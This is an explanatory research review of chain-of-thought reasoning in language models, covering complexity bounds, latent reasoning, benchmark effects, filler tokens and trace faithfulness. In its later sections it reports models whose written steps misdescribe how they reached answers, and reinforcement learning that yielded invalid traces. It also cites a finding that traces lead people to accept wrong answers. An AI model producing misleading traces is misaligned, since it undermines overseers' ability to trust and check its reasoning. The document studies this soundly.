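If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a trace of about log n steps is too short for the five cups. Simplified models of attention give sharper lower bounds. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied networks in which each attention head reads from a single position. They proved lower bounds on trace length for parity and other finite-state problems, multiplication, medians and graph reachability. They also showed how to multiply N-digit numbers with a trace whose length grows as N log N, whereas the schoolbook method needs about N² products of digits.

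*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) instead limits how much information can pass between parts of the input. Under this limit, the trace must grow at least linearly with n for graph reachability, a triplet-matching problem, and deciding whether most of n bits are 1. The total computation for attention then grows at least as n².

The last of these bounds holds because the simplified model limits how much information attention can pass on. A single majority gate solves the problem, and without that limit an attention head with log n bits of precision could also solve it by averaging over all the inputs. How far these bounds apply to real language models depends on how well their attention averages over long inputs.

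### The same number of iterations without words

Latent reasoning repeats the computation on internal vectors without writing words in between. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) analyzed two designs. Coconut (chain of continuous thought) uses the final hidden vector as the next input. A looped transformer sends the vectors of all positions back through the same layers.

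A chain of thought carries out operations one at a time, so the number of steps it needs grows with the number of operations. A latent reasoner with sufficiently wide vectors can do all the operations that are ready in parallel, so the number of iterations grows only with the depth of the calculation. Combining 64 permutations in pairs takes 63 operations but only 6 rounds. In Xu and Sato's experiments on lists of 64, looped transformers scored 100% with 6 loops and 0.8% with 4, which is about the accuracy of guessing among 120 options. With a chain of thought, accuracy was 0.8% at 16 steps and 100% at 32.

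They proved a general version of this. With (log n)ᵏ iterations and log n bits of precision, latent reasoners solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, the class for threshold circuits of depth proportional to (log n)ᵏ. With the same number of written steps, a model can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. Latent reasoners can therefore solve more problems if the two classes differ, which is again unproved. For k = 1, log n loops are enough to solve the five-cups problem, while log n written steps are not unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

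Each loop recomputes every position, so it takes more arithmetic than writing one token, and the latent constructions also need more parameters. Xu and Sato argue that the time taken is still comparable, because generating one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Loops were not more accurate in every experiment. On edit distance, the smallest total weight of edits needed to turn one string into another, 8 loops gave 90.7% accuracy and 64 written steps gave 94.8%.

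Written steps can use randomness, which these latent designs lack, because a program can draw each token at random. A model can therefore write out random candidates, check them, and estimate how many solutions a problem has. Xu and Sato proved that this gives written steps an advantage in approximate counting and sampling, assuming that randomized approximate counting is strictly more powerful than the deterministic kind.

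That assumption is less certain than TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Many complexity theorists expect that efficient algorithms can always do without randomness, and a strong form of this belief would make the assumption false. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that computations with logarithmic memory don't need randomness, one of the results listed in *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026). Even if the assumption is false, written steps might still have a practical advantage. When the task was to colour graphs at random, the model using written steps spread its answers more evenly over the valid colourings, while the looped model favoured a smaller set.

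### Finding the solution by training

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them. Multiplication lies in TC⁰, so constant-depth networks that multiply in a single pass exist. The circuit limit therefore doesn't explain why frontier models fail at five-digit products without written steps. That failure must come from what the models learned or from their size and design.

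Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that training can find a step-by-step solution to problems like the five cups. Their network has one layer and no built-in information about positions. The input is a list of clauses such as b = g(a), where the action g turns the value of a into the value of b. The network learns by gradient descent to write out the values one after another. This was the first such guarantee for a problem that lies outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

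They also asked whether a network trained on short lists can handle longer ones. The answer depends on how many actions turn one given value into another. If there is always exactly one, a network trained on lists of constant length can handle lengths that grow as a power of d, the maximum length in their setting. If there are many, it can handle only a constant multiple of the training length, because other clauses in the input draw attention away from the relevant one.

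By this criterion, recording more can make a long trace more reliable. If a model tracks the entire row of five cups, only one of the 120 permutations turns 23145 into 23541, which is the favourable case. A model that tracks only cup 1 would write a shorter trace, 1, 3, 5, 4, 5, but 24 different permutations move a cup from place 1 to place 3. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on rotations of six values stayed nearly perfect on much longer lists, while one trained on single places under permutations of five did poorly.

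Training on the network's own output can overcome this limit. In each round, the network solves problems of one length and then learns from its own traces, which lets it solve problems twice as long. It therefore reaches length d after a number of rounds proportional to log d, and ten rounds multiply the length by 1,024.

### When knowledge is local

Steps can also help for a reason unrelated to depth. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) traces the benefit to the locality of experience, the tendency of training data to show closely related things together and distant ones apart.

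Suppose a model has read weather reports covering towns A and B, and others covering B and C, but none covering both A and C. It rains on half of all days, neighbouring towns have the same weather 90% of the time, and knowing the weather in A doesn't help predict C once we know the weather in B. If it is raining in A, the model has no data linking A directly to C, so a direct guess about C may be no better than 50%. If the model first writes down a guess for B and then uses it to predict C, it has data for both steps. Over many sampled traces, the probability of rain in C averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, the correct value.

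Prystawski and colleagues proved that such a gap exists for simple chains of variables. They then trained language models on samples from larger networks of related variables, with each sample showing only some of the variables. Intermediate steps helped only when the samples grouped together variables that directly influenced one another. Models that trained on these samples and used intermediate steps also needed much less data than models trained on all the variables at once.

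A model can do the weather calculation in a single pass, so the circuit theorems predict no benefit from writing it out. The locality account can therefore explain gains on questions that need little serial computation but combine facts that rarely appear together.

### Computation without convergence

None of the expressivity constructions requires the trace to approach a resting point. The Turing-machine trace follows whatever program the machine runs, and the circuit trace evaluates gates until none are left. Some programs do relax toward one, such as Newton's method for square roots, and a trace can execute them like any other efficient algorithm.

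The cups behave differently because every permutation is reversible, so the same instruction can never turn two different rows into the same row. If a model miswrites 23541 as 23514 and makes no other mistake, the next rows are 32541 and 13254 instead of 32514 and 43251. Cups 1 and 4 are swapped in every row from the error onward, and no further instruction from the list can make the two versions match again.

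## How much intermediate steps improve results

If written steps help mainly by allowing more serial computation, they should raise scores a lot on arithmetic and very little on questions that need a single fact. Most measurements show this pattern. The size of the gain is harder to measure, because many models write out steps even when told not to and longer traces sometimes lower accuracy.

### The first measurements

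Wei and colleagues tested Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. PaLM solved 17.9% of the problems when the examples in its prompt gave only the answers, and 56.9% when the examples also showed intermediate steps. Gains like this appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than they did without them. Even the largest models gained little or nothing on problems that take a single operation.

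Kojima and colleagues reported similar figures for prompting with the sentence "Let's think step by step". It raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of multi-step word problems. Accuracy did not clearly improve on two easier arithmetic sets, and it fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions.

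On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the measured effect of intermediate steps depended on the cue used to prompt for an answer. With a cue tailored to the format, adding steps raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%, but with the plain cue "The answer is", accuracy fell from 54.3% to 52.3%. Accuracy with steps was similar under both cues, so the apparent gain of 42 points came from very poor direct answers. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable yes or no when answering directly with the tailored cue.

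### Where the gains concentrate

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers. These papers contained 1,218 such comparisons. A chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, which a program could solve, such as sorting words. The average gain was 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

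They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but made little or no difference on commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension. It also raised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but up to 95% of that improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

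A further experiment separated planning from execution. The model first wrote a plan for a GSM8K problem as a Python program. It then either answered immediately, worked through the program step by step, or passed it to a Python interpreter. On many datasets, the plan alone accounted for less than half of the gain, and models needed to work through the steps to do well. The interpreter did even better in most cases. We would expect these results if the steps mainly supply serial computation.

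Newer models show the same split. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) measured three models with and without written steps:

| Benchmark | Task | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | +60.6 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | +60.5 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | +3.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science questions | +1.4 |
| HumanEval | short programs | +1.2 |

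The HumanEval average combines gains of 9.1 and 23.2 points for two models with a loss of 28.7 points for the third, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. That model wrote correct programs 74.4% of the time when it answered directly and 45.7% of the time after reasoning.

The study also tested a stronger hypothesis from circuit theory, that intermediate steps would lower accuracy on tasks within TC⁰. The steps made almost no difference on MMLU and ARC. Circuit theory gives little reason to expect a loss, since being able to solve a problem in one pass doesn't make a longer method worse. It also can't classify a benchmark of short questions, because its classes are defined for inputs of unlimited length.

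### When the direct answer contains reasoning

To measure how much reasoning helps, researchers need to know how well the model does without it. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to stop the model from writing out its reasoning in the direct condition.

The comparison included two kinds of direct answer. A requested answer is the model's reply to a prompt for the final answer without any working. For a forced answer, the program writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply, and the model can add at most 16 tokens. This is the forced-answer readout applied before the model has written any trace.

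On GSM8K, an average of 43% of the answers requested from 29 open-weight models were longer than 16 tokens, though the share ranged from 0% to 100% across models. One model was told to show no working on a fraction division problem, but began by explaining that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. Such reasoning was common in the long answers to mathematics questions and almost absent from the short ones.

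A step-by-step prompt can add little even when the steps themselves help a lot, because the model may write them without being asked. With its reasoning mode off, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the numerical questions in MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, even when asked for only the answer. Asking it to think step by step gained 2.7 points over asking for only the answer, and 16.0 points over forcing it to give only the answer. If long direct answers were exactly as good as a chain of thought and short ones exactly as good as forced answers, the prompt could help only on the remaining 21% of questions. The expected gain would be 16.0 × 0.21, or about 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7.

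The same argument applies even more strongly to reasoning models, which write a trace by default. According to Ariel and colleagues, three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their current flagship models, so researchers can get a direct answer only by asking for one or by writing the start of it themselves.

The choice of baseline also changed other conclusions. In about one in five pairs of models, it reversed which model gained more. Showing models five solved questions before a GSM8K problem appeared to lower scores by 5.7 points when answers were requested, but raised them by 2.9 points when answers were forced. The solved questions contained only answers, and with them in the prompt the models almost stopped reasoning unprompted, as the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

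The requested answer is the better baseline for deciding whether to add a sentence to a prompt, and the forced answer is better for measuring what written steps contribute. Forcing can disturb a model, though. For example, one of the 29 gave unusual answers when the program began the model's reply.

### Reasoning models without their traces

Researchers can also remove the reasoning after a model has written it. In *Ceiling of a Task*, researchers replaced the traces of four open-weight reasoning models with filler text and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 points. On AIME, a harder American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 on the 2025 problems.

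Larger models solved more of MATH-500 without their traces, but the traces still added about as many points as they did for smaller models. This may not hold for stronger models. Qwen4-Max gained much less on similar problems, 16 points, although that experiment used prompted steps and prevented reasoning in a different way.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared a model's responses with thinking mode on and off by estimating the probability of a correct final answer at each step. The share of responses where this probability was high throughout rose from 24% with thinking off to 61% with thinking on. Relatively little of the improvement came from responses that started badly and recovered.

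These figures suggest that thinking mode makes success more predictable from the start. The study also takes them to mean that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. That goes too far if the estimates come from letting the model finish, because the potential can then be high before the model has done any of the necessary work, as in the long multiplication.

Reasoning can also help with factual questions, where the older prompting experiments found little benefit. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model answered 20.1% correctly at a setting that produced no reasoning tokens, and 41.4% when it used an average of 477. On FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%.

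The locality of training data could explain part of this, although it fits FRAMES better than SimpleQA. Thinking also did not reduce hallucinations in every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points of accuracy on SimpleQA, but its rate of hallucinated answers rose from 29.1% to 48.1%. The study's title refers to a different comparison, between shorter and longer thinking in models that already think.

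### Tasks where steps lower accuracy

Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they put their thoughts into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six such tasks and found that chain-of-thought prompting greatly reduced performance on three.

The first task was learning an artificial grammar. The model read 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then had to decide whether a new string followed them. Invalid strings differed from valid ones by a single letter, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% with a chain of thought. Accuracy fell less for most of the other models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly, but these are different models, so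 reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

In the second task, models saw a person and then had to pick out the same person from five photographs of people matching the same description. All six models did worse after reasoning in words, although one of the losses was small enough to be chance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. A description such as "brown hair, middle-aged" fits every photograph, so putting a face into words discards the details that distinguish it, which is a disadvantage of the narrow channel described earlier.

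The third task involved rules with exceptions. Models sorted ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess, and repeated the list until they got every vehicle right or had made 15 passes. One feature predicted the group for 80% of the vehicles, while each vehicle had a unique licence plate. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 with a chain of thought. When it reasoned, it still got only about eight out of ten right after 15 passes, although the feedback in its context contained every correct answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning led it to favour the general rule over the plates. When they told it to match plates, the disadvantage disappeared.

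The other three tasks gave mixed results, and some models improved greatly. GPT-4o went from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of questions about whether two statements contradict each other. People without training in logic do worse at this after explaining how both statements could be true, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about logic. So difficulty for people is a useful but unreliable guide to where steps may fail. Liu and colleagues chose these tasks to find failures, so the results don't show how common failures are.

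Two papers from 2026 also report mixed results. In *BrainBench*, a test of common sense, extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means but hurt on some trick questions where the model's first answer was right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* found that longer thinking was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe or intend, and that limiting thinking tokens helped. Models also tended to start from an answer option and look for a justification, and they did better when they had to reason before matching their answer to an option.

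### Hard questions and long traces

Wrong answers often come with long traces. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones on difficult benchmarks. Difficult questions produce both mistakes and long traces, so this difference does not show that the extra tokens caused the mistakes.

Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right with traces of 1,000 tokens and 95% with traces of 2,000. It gets 30% of hard questions right with 4,000 tokens and 45% with 8,000. Doubling the length improves accuracy on both kinds. But if we plot all the traces together, length appears to reduce accuracy sharply, because traces under 3,000 tokens are right at least 90% of the time and those over 3,000 at most 45% of the time.

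Ariel and colleagues found direct evidence that difficulty lengthens responses. They rated each question's difficulty by how often other models got it wrong when forced to answer immediately. On both mathematics benchmarks, when a model was asked for only the answer, the odds of a long reply were 11% higher for a question rated 10 points harder.

To find out how length itself affects results, we need to compare traces of different lengths on the same question. Even then, a trace may be long because the model made a mistake and is trying to resolve the resulting contradiction, so experiments that deliberately change the length are more informative.

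### More thinking on the same question

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, studied the effect of reasoning length in two ways. In the natural setup, they sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. In the controlled setup, they asked for more or less reasoning, for example by specifying a token budget. They also designed new tasks, because accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on GSM8K and other standard arithmetic tests.

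One task told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. The correct answer was always 2. In both setups, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its traces grew. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its traces grew, but only in the natural setup, where its longest traces may have been long because the reasoning was already going wrong. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 remained fairly stable. When irrelevant Python code replaced the probabilities, Opus 4's accuracy dropped to about 80%, while o3's improved with more reasoning in the controlled setup.

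Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but with more reasoning Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress. A few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this. The difference between natural and controlled reasoning length was clearest on logic puzzles. Longer natural responses were less accurate for nearly every model, whereas controlled increases in length improved accuracy for some models and gave noisy results for others. In the longest natural traces, models kept testing hypotheses and questioning their own deductions. This fits the idea that accuracy falls with natural length partly because models write longer traces when they are struggling with a problem.

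In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) forced models to reason for longer. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced it with "Wait" and made the model continue. They tested three reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy rose at first and then fell in every case. In one, it rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980.

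Not every experiment has found a decline. *s1* (2025) measured accuracy against the number of thinking tokens and reports that its methods eventually levelled off or reached a practical limit, such as the length of text the model could take in. Its best AIME result was 57% at 7,320 tokens. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), concludes that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. It also describes reasoning models using tens or hundreds of times more tokens than non-reasoning models on trivial problems, for very little gain. Sometimes they discarded a correct answer supplied to them and resumed thinking.

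### Why accuracy might rise and then fall

One explanation is that more steps give more chances for mistakes. *The Deterministic Horizon* attributes this explanation to Wu and colleagues, who also found that the best length is shorter for more capable models.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model divides a task into k steps, and each step fails with probability a/k² + b. The first term shrinks as the steps get smaller and easier, while b is the chance of a slip in any step, however easy. The probability of getting every step right is

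(1 − a/k² − b)ᵏ

With a = 1 and b = 0.01, the success rate is 77% for 5 steps, 82% for 10 and 65% for 40. A more capable model, with a = 0.25, does best with 5 steps and succeeds 90% of the time. Accuracy rises and then falls as steps are added, and it peaks at fewer steps for more capable models.

This calculation assumes that no step corrects an earlier one, as in the multiplication of 47 by 36. If later steps reliably corrected errors, as they do in the square-root recipe, extra steps would not reduce accuracy in this way. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes a different source of error, the limited capacity of attention.

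Ghosal and colleagues explain their curves by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified picture, answers lie on a line and follow a bell curve with variance σ². The reward is another bell curve, centred on the correct answer, with variance σᵣ². If the two centres are a distance d apart, the average reward is

exp(−d²/2s) / √(2πs), where s = σ² + σᵣ²

The average reward is largest when s = d². For d = 2 and σᵣ² = 1, it is 0.054 when the answers don't vary, 0.121 when σ² = 3, and 0.039 when σ² = 99. A moderate spread raises the average because some answers land near the correct one, but a large spread scatters most of them far from it. When the answers are centred on the correct one, any additional spread lowers the average reward.

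To check this, they sampled several answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model after each added "Wait", and the answers did become more varied. They conclude that the initial gains are an illusion produced by randomness rather than better reasoning. But their explanation assumes that the centre of the distribution stays fixed, and greater spread alone does not show this. If the centre did stay fixed, the model's most common answer would not improve with extra thinking, which a majority vote over many samples could test.

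They found that, with a total budget of about 16,000 tokens, running several independent traces and taking a majority vote improved accuracy by up to about 20% over extending one trace.

### Losing a correct answer

The fifth test of the relaxation comparison is whether extra time can harm an answer the model has already reached. A lower average for long traces doesn't show that it can, because some of those traces may never have been close to the right answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues name the relevant cases. In an escape, the correct answer is the most likely one at the beginning of the trace but not at the end. In a failed rescue, it becomes the most likely one partway through and then loses its lead. They also identify detours, in which the correct answer loses its lead and later regains it.

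Ghosal and colleagues' intervention gives stronger evidence than a comparison of different traces, because the runs that ended near 16,000 tokens had earlier passed through the lengths at which accuracy was highest. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 70.3%, so, apart from sampling noise, about 17 more questions in every 100 must have gone from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On the questions that went from right to wrong, the correct answer was not a resting point, because the model moved away from it as it kept reasoning.

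However, the program also changed the text. "Wait" suggests that something is wrong, so a model may abandon a correct answer because of the word itself rather than the extra time. The small distilled models in this experiment may also behave differently from larger ones when made to continue past their normal stopping point. Gema and colleagues' controlled setup only asks for more reasoning in advance, yet Claude Opus 4 still lost 10 to 15 points on counting two pieces of fruit.

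## Whether the content of the steps does the work

Writing out steps could raise a model's score because the model runs more forward passes before it answers, or because it can reread its intermediate results. The comparison with relaxation depends on rereading, since a trace can be the path of a process moving toward a solution only if later steps use what earlier ones recorded.

Even when a model's answer depends on the steps it writes, those steps may misdescribe how it reached the answer. In multiplying 47 by 36, a model might recall 47 × 6 = 282, write a digit-by-digit derivation around it, and then use 282 in the final sum. The sum would depend on the trace, but the derivation would not describe how the model got 282. Whether the answer depends on the trace and whether the trace is accurate therefore need separate tests.

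### Dots in place of steps

One way to remove the content is to replace the steps with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, that are the same for every question. The model gets extra positions for computation, but because the dots are fixed, they can't carry results back to the first layer, and the number of layers still limits the number of dependent steps. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) points out that even polynomially many filler tokens leave a transformer inside TC⁰, because they make the equivalent circuit larger but not deeper.

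They looked for a task where a larger circuit would be enough. In their version of a problem called 3SUM, the model reads a list of digit strings and decides whether any three add up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A written trace can list the sums of all pairs, 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90, and the model then checks whether a third entry brings any of them to zero. These sums don't depend on each other, so the model can compute a different one at each dot.

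A four-layer transformer trained on a mixture of written sums and dots solved lists of 12 with 100% accuracy using only dots. A model that answered immediately reached 66%, close to chance, despite five times as much training. But models had difficulty learning to use the dots. Models trained on dots alone gained nothing from them. When the written examples contained steps that depended on earlier ones, as ordinary reasoning does, models also gained nothing from the dots in eight of nine training runs.

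Filler tokens did not improve the performance of language models from 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but they do help many newer models. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models read a problem and a line of counting as filler, then answer immediately. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports similar tests on 13 models, and Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied two open-weight models in more detail.

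| Source | Model | Task | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4.5 | easy competition mathematics | 45.2% | 51.0% |
| *Not All LLM Reasoning* | Claude Opus 4.5 | four-digit multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| *Not All LLM Reasoning* | GPT-5.2 | four-digit multiplication | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | a recalled number plus a given one | 54% | 72% |
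| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | systems of equations | 31% | 61% |
| Brauer and colleagues | Kimi K2 | systems of equations | 18% | 36% |

Filler can also help on multiple-choice exams. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on MMLU and ARC, with smaller models tending to gain more.

Written reasoning helps far more than filler on the competition problems. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of them when it could use 12,000 reasoning tokens, a gain of about 45 points. Filler raised its score by about 6 points.

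Some of the effect of filler is also unrelated to solving the problem. On generated arithmetic, Greenblatt found that counting to 100 cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem ten times raised it to 68.3%. Lists of animals or colours made one Qwen model stop using the required answer format, and its multiplication score fell to almost zero. In another Qwen model, filler still improved multiplication when *Not All LLM Reasoning* blocked the filler positions from attending to the question. The model can't have used those positions to work on the problem, so the gain must have come from something else, such as a change in how it distributed its attention.

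The evidence of real computation at the filler positions is better for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to vectors from earlier layers, to see which tokens those vectors favoured. When DeepSeek V3 added the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared at early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still present but the sum was missing.

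They also tested whether the model used this information. They copied the stored keys and values at the dots from one question into another that asked for a different fact but added the same number. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave it 13% of the time.

The same readout suggests that dots work differently from written steps. On systems of equations, intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers whether the model used dots or answered immediately, but with dots they were spread over more positions. When the model wrote its reasoning, each value appeared just before it wrote that value. Dots seem to give the model more positions to compute in during a single pass, whereas written steps let it use the result of one pass in the next.

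### Faulty reasoning in the prompt

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, instead kept the steps in a prompt's worked examples but made them wrong. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid steps are 42 − 32 = 10 (how many more the sister has), 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39, with no explanation for the 6.

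They gave such prompts to a version of GPT-3 and measured its accuracy on 800 problems from GSM8K.

| Steps in the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 15.4% |
| valid | 48.5% |
| invalid | 39.5% |
| shuffled into the wrong order | 23.1% |
| unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

Examples with invalid steps preserved almost three quarters of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. When the model answered correctly, its own steps were almost always valid, so it was not copying the faulty reasoning. The examples seem mainly to have shown the model what form its output should take, and it could already do the arithmetic. Validity therefore mattered less in the prompt than relevance and order did, but this result doesn't show whether the model needed valid steps in its own trace.

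### Traces from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models from scratch on a task where a program can check every step. The model reads a 30 × 30 maze, writes a trace of A\* search, and then writes a path from start to goal. A\* is a standard algorithm that explores the most promising cells first, ranking each by the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. The trace records each cell when the algorithm adds it to the list of candidates or finishes with it.

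One group of models learned from correct traces and another from swapped traces, which paired each maze and its correct path with the search trace of an unrelated maze. Each full training set had 500,000 mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues then continued training with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths.

| Mazes in training and testing | Traces in training | Correct paths | After reinforcement learning |
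|---|---|---|---|
| without loops | none | 10.0% | not tested |
| without loops | correct | 79.9% | 89.6% |
| without loops | swapped | 83.3% | 99.5% |
| with loops | correct | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| with loops | swapped | 89.1% | 98.5% |

Models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they found more correct paths. Training on correct data did not guarantee valid traces either. On mazes harder than those in training, only about half of one model's correct paths followed a valid trace. In the model trained on mazes with loops, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 33 points, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended only on the path, so the model was not penalized for invalid traces.

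A search through another maze contains no information about the walls in the maze being solved, so models trained on swapped traces must have found the path in their internal computation. The experiment shows that valid steps aren't necessary for a large gain on this task, but not whether the irrelevant tokens worked as filler or helped the models learn in some other way.

We still can't conclude that models trained on correct traces made no use of them. In a smaller experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell at first and recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They take this to mean that consistency matters more than meaning. But we would also expect a dip if models used correct traces where they could, because a model trained on a mixture can't always distinguish the correct traces from the swapped ones.

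### Changing a written value

Editing a trace while the model is using it tests this reliance directly. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to multiply by writing out each digit product and carry. They then changed one number in a trace, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. If the trace works like a program's variables, the new number should change the result predictably.

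In one case, a carry was changed from 2 to 4, and the model then wrote 8493 × 7 = 59,471 instead of 59,451, as the schoolbook method requires with that carry. The model gave the predicted answer in 7,383 of 9,999 edited multiplications (74%). The success rate was higher on a second task, finding the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers.

The model needed the values themselves, in some form it could use, but the surrounding words mattered much less. Models trained on traces without labels such as "digit" and "carry" did about as well as those trained on the full text. Replacing each digit-level result in the multiplication with a single vector also made almost no difference.

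Almost half of the failures were shortcuts. In one trace, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still gave the original partial product. Although the trace set out the calculation digit by digit, the model had apparently copied 7967, since multiplying by 1 requires no calculation. It then used that partial product in the final sum, so the trace was still part of the computation even though it misdescribed one step.

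The maze and multiplication results are compatible because the same kind of network can learn to use its trace or to answer without relying on it, depending on its training. Swapped maze traces contain nothing that predicts the correct path, so relying on them would not help a model. In multiplication traces, each partial product helps determine the answer, and Zhu and colleagues found that models without a trace struggled with numbers of three or more digits.

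These were small models trained on one task at a time. For general reasoning models, the most direct evidence here comes from *Ceiling of a Task*, which reports that accuracy falls sharply when filler text replaces their traces. If the extra positions had been enough, accuracy would have stayed about the same.

### The sceptics' case and the replies

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens*, object to calling intermediate tokens reasoning or thinking. They accept that these tokens improve accuracy, but they call it wishful and poorly supported to assume that a person can read them as a logical route to the solution.

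Kambhampati and colleagues argue that because the reward in training usually doesn't depend on the steps, any resemblance between the steps and human reasoning may be an accidental result of learning from human text. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces. They say that retraining it to write readable English made its solutions less accurate, with no measured improvement in the validity of the traces.

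They also think reasoning traces easily mislead readers. R1 can write pages about a small problem, and people notice familiar phrases without being able to check the whole trace. DeepSeek presented the word "aha" in one trace as a moment of insight. The word can mark a sudden change of mind in a person, but they argue that in the model it only adds one token to the input of the next forward pass. They report a study in which showing people a trace, or a summary of one, made them more likely to accept wrong answers. They recommend checking the solution instead, where possible with a program designed for that type of problem.

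They suggest instead viewing the trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely. Such an addition needn't be readable or even consist of words.

*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens from reasoning text, which is the same sequence read as English. Each forward pass starts afresh, so the tokens record the state of the process and carry it from one pass to the next. On this view too, the English meaning can be a poor guide to what the tokens do, even though the computation uses them.

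The multiplication experiment supports this. It also weakens the argument about "aha", because it shows that a single token can make a large difference. Changing one carry digit altered everything that depended on it. A similar edit could test whether "aha" makes such a difference in a particular trace.

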